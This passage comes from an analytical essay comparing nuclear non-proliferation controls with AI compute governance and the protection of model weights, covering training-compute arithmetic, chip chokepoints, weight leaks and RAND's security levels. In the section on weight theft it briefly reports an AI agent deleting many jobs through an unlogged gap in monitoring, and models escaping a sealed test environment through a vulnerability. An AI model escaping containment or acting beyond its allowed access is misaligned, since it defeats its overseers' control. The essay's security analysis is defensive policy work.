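The results of Khan's sales depended heavily on the buyer. Khan said the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. North Korea chose a better Pakistani centrifuge model and moved quickly to make the parts itself. Even so, Khan's network didn't speed up North Korea's first nuclear test, which used plutonium.

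The network also made its customers easier to detect. They all used the same parts, so Western intelligence agencies knew what to look for. In October 2003 they tracked components for 1,000 centrifuges from a factory in Malaysia to the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, and had the ship intercepted. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and the president soon pardoned him.

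Montgomery calls the net effect of these sales a success for non-proliferation, because the technology was hard to use and easy to trace. That seems generous in Iran's case. Khan's centrifuges gave Iran a poor start, but it had more than thirty years to improve on them, and by June 2025 it had built up a large stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent.

Nuclear information leaked repeatedly, but every recipient still had to produce the material. The leaks saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year or two, and may have saved Pakistan no time in building its centrifuge. This record offers limited reassurance about stolen model weights, which are closer to enriched uranium than to a centrifuge design because the thief does not have to produce them.

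### The treaty and the suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members promise not to make or acquire such weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

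A weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. A member can build up the means to make fissile material while under inspection, then leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1978 the group published common rules, with a "trigger list" of goods, including reactors and enrichment equipment, that a member should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group added rules for dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can make either centrifuge parts or ordinary products. It also began requiring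 buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities as a condition of supply. The rules are not legally binding, and each government decides which exports to license.

Khan's network got round these controls by buying parts and shipping them through front companies. In December 2001 his chief lieutenant signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 aluminium components with an engineering company in Malaysia, which did not belong to the suppliers' group. The company later said it had thought the components were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Braun and Chyba call the trade among newer nuclear states and aspiring ones "second-tier proliferation" and consider it a serious challenge to any system that restricts supply.

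In 2026 the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the treaty could be a model for international negotiations on AI safety. Its value as a model depends on how much the treaty and the export controls did to keep the number of nuclear states small.

### Why nine states and not twenty-five?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built a few and later dismantled them. It is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that were under its own control.

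Technical difficulty explains less of this gap than it once did. Kemp, quoted in the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), says at least twenty countries have built or acquired centrifuge technology. He argues that nearly any state could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. A declassified study by the American contractor Union Carbide reached a similar conclusion about less developed countries, though it expected those in a hurry to need outside help, according to the National Security Archive. Kemp also finds that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, as MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts* reports.

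One working centrifuge is far short of the thousand or so needed for a bomb a year. But if so many states have mastered the basic technology, many of those without a bomb must have had other reasons to stop.

American protection was one reason some states did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan both looked into nuclear weapons while under that protection, and neither built them. Protection also gave the United States leverage, and in the mid-1970s it put its alliance with South Korea in question to make Seoul give up a secret weapons programme and cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Protection and control of fissile material both help explain that case, since the United States used a security guarantee to keep an ally from getting the means to make plutonium.

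Other states had no strong reason to want the bomb. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored building one but went no further, and says Brazil and Argentina pursued it only to a limited extent. Some scholars give more weight to norms. They argue that as more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, acquiring the bomb came to be seen less as a mark of national prestige and more as breaking a promise.

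Political scientists have used statistics to separate these influences, comparing many countries over several decades. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they faced external threats and lacked a great power's protection. Economic development and weak ties to the world economy also mattered. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) likewise found that guarantees made allies less likely to seek the bomb.

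In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that both security threats and technical capability helped explain which states started weapons programmes. NPT members were less likely to start one, but the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. Even the result for members is hard to interpret, because a government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing.

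Such studies are better at showing which factors matter than at ranking them. Only about ten states have ever built a nuclear weapon, so reclassifying one or two can change a result. It is also hard to tell from the data how many governments never started a weapons program because they expected that they couldn't get the material.

There is less dispute that states often fail to build the bomb even when they want it and receive foreign help. Montgomery cites the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and judges that they had limited success. Regimes built around one ruler seem to seek the bomb more often but succeed less, because they run complex projects badly. Many of the states that most need foreign help are therefore among the worst at using it.

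Jenkins observes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. On this evidence, most states that never seriously tried to build a bomb held back for reasons of security and motive. Controls on material and equipment mainly affected the few that did try, by making the work slower, more expensive and easier to detect. The delay helped when a government lost interest in the bomb before it could build one. Libya paid Khan's network more than $100 million but gave up before it had a weapon, while North Korea persisted and built one.

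## What is scarce in building a frontier AI model?

Governments could slow a nuclear programme by controlling fissile material, because every programme needed it. The nearest equivalent in training a frontier model is computation, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training also takes data, algorithms and skilled people. But chips and the time to run them account for 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Fissile material took an even larger share of the Manhattan Project's spending.

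### The arithmetic of training

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model they usually estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 comes from counting the steps. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, because the computer has to trace the error back both to the weights and to the signals that pass between the network's layers.

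Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12), or about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure, which it also calculated from the parameters and the data.

Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so N in the formula should count only those weights. Developers also use a growing amount of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Much of that compute goes into generating the attempts, which takes two operations per weight per token instead of the six in the formula.

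The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 27 times as much as Nemotron-4. To convert compute into money, Epoch AI first works out the number of chip-hours,

chip-hours = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600),

and multiplies by the price of an hour. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 percent of their peak. A run the size of Grok 4's would then take about 350 million chip-hours, or 120,000 H100s for four months. At $2 an hour it would cost $700 million, and at roughly 1,000 watts a chip it would draw 120 megawatts (MW).

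Those results are close to published estimates. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. In Poleg's companion chart, *Frontier training power draw*, the largest run draws more than 100 MW. Both charts use Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent, and they cover only models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

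Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better chips explain most of the difference, as their performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023 (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). Leading developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, but if the record for training compute has kept rising fivefold a year since Grok 4, it reached nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

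The final training run is only part of what a model costs. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* reports that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the total development cost of several earlier frontier models, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A rival that could afford one record-breaking run would still be far from matching a leading company's budget.

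### From lithography machine to data centre

A factory makes an AI chip by building up billions of transistors on a silicon disc, layer by layer, using light to print each layer's pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows features smaller than a virus. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines, and one machine weighs 165 tons.

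Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and expanding in Japan and Germany.

An AI processor repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, and it has to wait if the memory is slow. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging.

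Companies such as Nvidia design the chips but don't manufacture them. By the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of AI chips sold and more than 66 percent of the computing power in use. Five American companies, led by Google, own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from these companies and other cloud providers.

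| Stage | Main holders | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One maker |
| Fabrication of AI processors | TSMC | Nearly all of world supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three makers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | One dominant supplier |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia designed over 66 percent of capacity in use |
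| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Own over 70 percent of capacity |

Several of these stages are chokepoints, controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access. Nuclear suppliers never had such a strong position. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al.) cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Khan's network could turn to a factory in Malaysia for centrifuge parts, but a buyer whom ASML turns away cannot get an EUV machine from anyone else. However, the AI chokepoints are spread over several countries, so no government controls all of them.

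The stage that limits AI chip production has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory became the constraint. The four big American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. Processor fabrication was less of a problem because the four designers used only about 11 percent of the most advanced capacity and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. Outbidding them will get harder as AI takes a larger share.

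Chips are scarce in a different way from fissile material. Demand for them has grown faster than factories can expand, but a rich enough buyer can usually get some. A state seeking nuclear weapons can't outbid other customers for plutonium, because the states that own it won't sell it for that purpose.

### Who has the computing power?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI recorded even faster growth in 2023, roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The 120,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example are less than 1 percent of that, so the largest runs can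 keep growing faster than chip sales for several years before they exhaust the supply.

Much of the new capacity goes into a few very large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest as of November 2026 was the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for its computers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The site figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is likely to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

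Colossus 2 ranks first by computing power, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This ranking can differ from the ranking by electrical power because some chips do more work per watt than others. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta expects to have a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

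The United States has far more of this capacity than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. By one estimate, Chinese companies owned a little over 5 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled chips, which would raise the share to perhaps 8 or 9 percent. Neither estimate includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so both understate how much they can use.

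Chinese sites are also smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

Yet even 10 percent of the world's AI computing power is well over a million H100-equivalents, many times more than a training run like Grok 4's would use. A country with that much can train a frontier model if it concentrates its chips. Its AI industry would be smaller than that of a rival with ten times as many chips, because it couldn't train such models as often, run as many experiments alongside them, or serve as many customers. Fissile material is different because a state with only a tenth of what a bomb requires can't build one.

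### How a chip resembles a centrifuge

The arithmetic also supports Sastry and colleagues' comparison of a chip to a centrifuge. Roughly 1,000 basic centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a year. An H100 averaging 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 8,000 H100s for a year, or about 100,000 for a month.

A state's nuclear "breakout time" is the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and it depends mainly on how many centrifuges the state has. A developer's stock of chips similarly determines how soon it could finish a model. Highly enriched uranium works just as well if it is made slowly, but a developer with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

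Chips survive use, as centrifuges do, so if a government stops selling them to a rival, the rival can keep training models on those it already has. But chips lose their value much faster than nuclear material does. Among leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Old chips still run at their original speed, but newer ones do more for the same money and electricity, and plutonium doesn't become outdated in this way. This helps a government that wants to deny chips to a rival, because a stock the rival can't renew falls behind within a few years.

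Inspectors would find chips harder to track than nuclear material, because chips emit no radiation. They could identify a large data centre by its electricity use and cooling equipment, which is how Epoch AI finds many of the sites it lists, but these signs reveal little about what the computers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

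The biggest difference between AI chips and enriched uranium may be the number of legitimate users. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, mostly to companies that wanted them for ordinary commercial work. Enriched uranium has few uses, and the level of enrichment is a clue to its purpose, because power stations don't need uranium enriched to 90 percent. A FLOP count gives no comparable clue, because the same model can write software for a bank or help to attack it.

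### Why AI has no significant quantity

The IAEA can set its significant quantities in kilograms because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. Legislators have tried to set similar thresholds for AI in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Nemotron-4 already exceeds that threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26.

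A higher compute threshold would not stay meaningful for long either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On current trends, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

The compute needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling as researchers find better training methods, network designs and data. If this algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^24 in three years, a 27-fold reduction. At the recent rate, chips would also get cheaper by a factor of about 3.3 over the same period. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of the training run from about $140 million, at $2 per chip-hour, to under $2 million.

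Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. One widely used estimate, which the online reference Longterm Wiki repeats, is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall about 150-fold at the fast end of that range and about 6-fold at the slow end.

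| Time for the requirement to halve | Improvement per year | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today | H100s needed to do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 350 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 55 |

To keep today's frontier abilities out of reach, a regulator would have to watch for clusters of over a thousand chips in the slow case and a few dozen in the fast one. Longterm Wiki also reports that the cost of training a model of equal performance falls tenfold each year. Cheaper chips would account for only about 1.5-fold of that, so better methods would account for nearly sevenfold, which is above the top of the other estimate's range.

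Newer evidence is consistent with rapid improvement but doesn't settle the rate. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers had selected and cleaned their data well. But a few benchmarks are a weak test of overall ability, and parameter count is only one of the two factors in training compute. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That range applies to the use of finished models, so it doesn't measure the rate of improvement in training.

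Falling compute requirements do not necessarily help a follower catch up, because the leaders benefit from better methods too. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP today. Over the next three years, one keeps to that amount while the other increases it fivefold a year, to about 1.25 × 10^28. If efficiency improves threefold a year for both, the first will be able to train a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, but the second will be using 125 times as much compute.

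Whether the threshold is rising or falling therefore depends on the danger. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, falls every year, so more people can afford it. But the compute a state needs to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead rises every year, because it depends on how much the leader has. For nuclear weapons, a single threshold works much better for both dangers, since a bomb with 6 kg of plutonium can destroy a city today as surely as it did in 1945, whatever its owner's rivals have built since.

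Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may mainly affect when an ability becomes widely available, and to whom, because better chips and methods will eventually let developers with much less compute achieve it. They also doubt that the frontier can keep advancing at its past rate indefinitely. On the trends they examined, a state-of-the-art training run would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP in 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. If the leaders' spending levels off before methods stop improving, followers can narrow the gap in compute.

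## How are finished weights copied, leaked or stolen?

A rival without the chips for a frontier training run could still get a frontier model by copying another developer's weights. The copying can take less than an hour, and the developer may never find out.

### The size of the file

Suppose a model has two trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is then 2 terabytes (TB), or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and the time needed to send it is

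time = size in bits / line speed.

A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10^10 bits a second, so it moves the file in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take about 53 minutes. RAND (2024), an American research institute that studied how to protect weights, also assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will grow.

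The IAEA counts 25 kg of HEU as roughly enough for one bomb. That much metal would fit in a rucksack, but a thief has to get into the vault, carry it out past the guards and probably take it across a border. The vault is then 25 kg short, and a second bomb requires another theft, whereas weights need to be transferred only once to make any number of copies.

The size of the file does give the defender one advantage, because a developer who notices a transfer and cuts it off part-way prevents most of the harm. Half of a weights file is nearly useless, since every answer has to pass through all the layers of the network, whereas half a stock of HEU still makes half as many bombs.

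Developers can also slow the transfer of stolen weights by limiting outgoing bandwidth. A model that writes 50 tokens a second for one customer sends out roughly 200 bytes a second, so serving 10,000 customers at once takes about 2 megabytes a second. If the developer capped a group of servers at that rate, sending out 2 TB would take more than 11 days, even if the servers sent nothing else. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of that name.

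### Why a theft may go unnoticed

After a theft of weights, the owner still has the original, so an audit like the IAEA's would find nothing missing. Counting copies would not help much, because developers make and delete them all the time. If one running copy occupies about 30 chips, a company with 300,000 chips serving customers runs about 10,000 copies, and the number changes with demand.

Developers therefore have to monitor who reads the file, and their monitoring has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, or the further agents that the first one started. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake, and Anthropic discovered the gap only because of the deletion. If the agents had only read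 files, there would have been no damage to prompt an investigation.

The theft of nuclear secrets could also go unnoticed for years. Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and did not confess until January 1950.

A developer who discovers that its weights were stolen cannot get the copy back. Governments have sometimes recovered nuclear equipment, as when the United States flew centrifuge parts out of Libya after it renounced its weapons programme in 2003. A state that promised to delete a stolen model could keep another copy on a disk, and no inspector could show that it hadn't. Diplomacy is therefore a much weaker remedy for stolen weights than for a nuclear programme.

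### The known leaks

In February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In late January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND considers at least one of these, and arguably both, an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

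In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. The leaks are good evidence that nobody can take back a published copy, but they provide little evidence of how well a company can guard weights it keeps to itself.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by experts from many countries, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have emerged since. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because the victim might not know about it or might keep quiet. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hack could damage national security without consequences for the hacked company if the public never finds out.

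Anthropic disclosed an unauthorised use of its models in 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for it obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The contractors were using a model on Anthropic's own computers, so the company could stop them by closing the connection. It couldn't stop someone running a copy elsewhere that way.

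Foreign intelligence services have also shown interest in the leading companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, mentions a bug found in an OpenAI meeting room. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied to work there, that it expected more to do so, and that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

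AI agents are a newer concern for model weights, whereas a uranium stockpile needs guarding only against people. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company must now guard against its own models hacking their way out, as well as against outsiders using AI to break in.

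### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale for protecting weights has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is defined by the most capable attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
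| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The highest level, SL5, is meant to stop operations like Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and reportedly cost about $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It asked them how feasible various attacks would be for each class of attacker, then took a rough average of the answers. Some of the experts disagreed considerably. RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, so a company just below level 3 may be almost as secure as one just above it, though stopping a major state is much harder than stopping a criminal gang.

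RAND had practical reasons to focus on weights, besides their value to a thief. Weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture (the design of its network), which is small enough for an engineer to remember. Most employees who use a model also don't need to read its weights.

### How secure are the leading companies?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who has studied the two companies and used to work for the National Security Council at the White House, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3 and that their security was well below what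 defence against China would require.

Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outside reviewer could miss protections as well as weaknesses. It matters less for the conclusion about states, because Anthropic had already said much the same about itself.

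In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws. The company says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand such attackers. The report lists ten protections, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how well most of them work.

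These limits go back to at least May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and first applied its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and protect the weights. That same month Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers the standard covers. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

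The security of weights also depends heavily on other companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights mostly in rented data centres that cloud providers own and staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that weights can be no more secure than the provider hosting them. It says that corporate espionage teams at those providers could probably defeat Anthropic's defences, a weakness that would breach the company's own policy. The post offers no evidence that any such team has tried. Its general point about dependence is sound, though, and Anthropic itself warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

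Anthropic gives two further reasons why protecting weights may get harder. The first is that models are improving faster than defences, which makes capable attackers more dangerous. The second is that stealing weights becomes more attractive as companies check customers more carefully and make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

The possible damage is also growing. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A spy inside one of those companies might now try to steal such discoveries as well as the weights.

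### What would better security cost?

Companies have begun to restrict access to their offices and watch their staff more closely. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that include monitoring its staff.

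Reaching the higher levels would disrupt research more. Rosen says companies would have to isolate systems from external networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow model development, because researchers share results, inspect one another's code and move between projects, all of which become harder when information is compartmentalized.

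Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much work better security takes. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The company gave fewer people and programs standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

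That is a substantial amount for a few months, and some of it went to reliability and privacy rather than protecting weights. Yet in August, with most of this work done, Anthropic still excluded the most capable state attackers from the threats its security standard covers. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much research time reaching level 4 or 5 would take.

Companies worry about a permanent slowdown from security because it could let rivals catch up. If a company leads its closest rival by L months, and security reduces its rate of progress by a fraction s while the rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts L / s months. A six-month lead would disappear after 30 months with a 20 percent slowdown, and after 12 months with a 50 percent slowdown. A rule that applied to all the leading companies would remove much of the problem between them, but it would not help against a foreign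 competitor outside the rule.

Anthropic has promised more ambitious security work before AI can automate most of its research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its plan for "moonshot R&D for security", meant to find unconventional protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. He doubts that the company is close to completing the set of measures that includes this plan.

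### Brundage's case against fatalism

Some people conclude that no company can keep its models from a determined state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls them "security doomers" and takes their reasons seriously. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Iran's elaborate precautions did not keep attackers out of Natanz. American companies also could not require security clearances for everyone, because many of their essential researchers are not citizens.

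Brundage would concentrate security on the weights of the most capable or sensitive models, which are too large to memorise and which few people need to handle directly. He would not try to keep most research ideas secret, since an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. Employees and customers could send questions to a model and receive answers through a narrow, closely watched channel. Guards would control access to the chips, and several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

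Judging roughly by current prices, that standard is high. Even the most expensive training runs with published estimates cost somewhat less than Stuxnet. A state that needed an operation on that scale to steal a model might do better to train its own if it had the chips, but a state without the chips would still have a reason to steal.

Brundage also points to cases where security has worked. Armed forces keep nuclear weapons ready for use, yet no terrorist has stolen and detonated one. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect secret cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars, while billions of people rely on the system. These examples are evidence that something can be protected while in use. But a cryptographic key can stay inside a few specialised devices, while a popular model's weights run on thousands of servers. The owner of a nuclear weapon can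 also notice that it is missing, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place.

Part of the plan depends on confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. When Brundage wrote in early 2025, this technology did not yet work at the scale of a large commercial model, and nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. He proposed that governments help pay for research on it and for secure software that many companies could share, so that no company would have to cover the whole cost alone.

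If the Financial Times account is right, the two leading American companies had still not clearly passed level 3 more than a year and a half later. That suggests slow progress, but it doesn't prove Brundage wrong, because he never expected companies to reach the highest levels alone. Rosen wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks they could do much more themselves and that the government should require them to.

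## What can a thief do with stolen weights and few chips?

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model avoids the cost of training it but still has to run it. That takes enough chip memory to hold the weights and enough computation to process every word the model reads or writes. Running one copy takes little of either, but running millions takes a substantial share of the world's AI chips.

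### What does one copy need?

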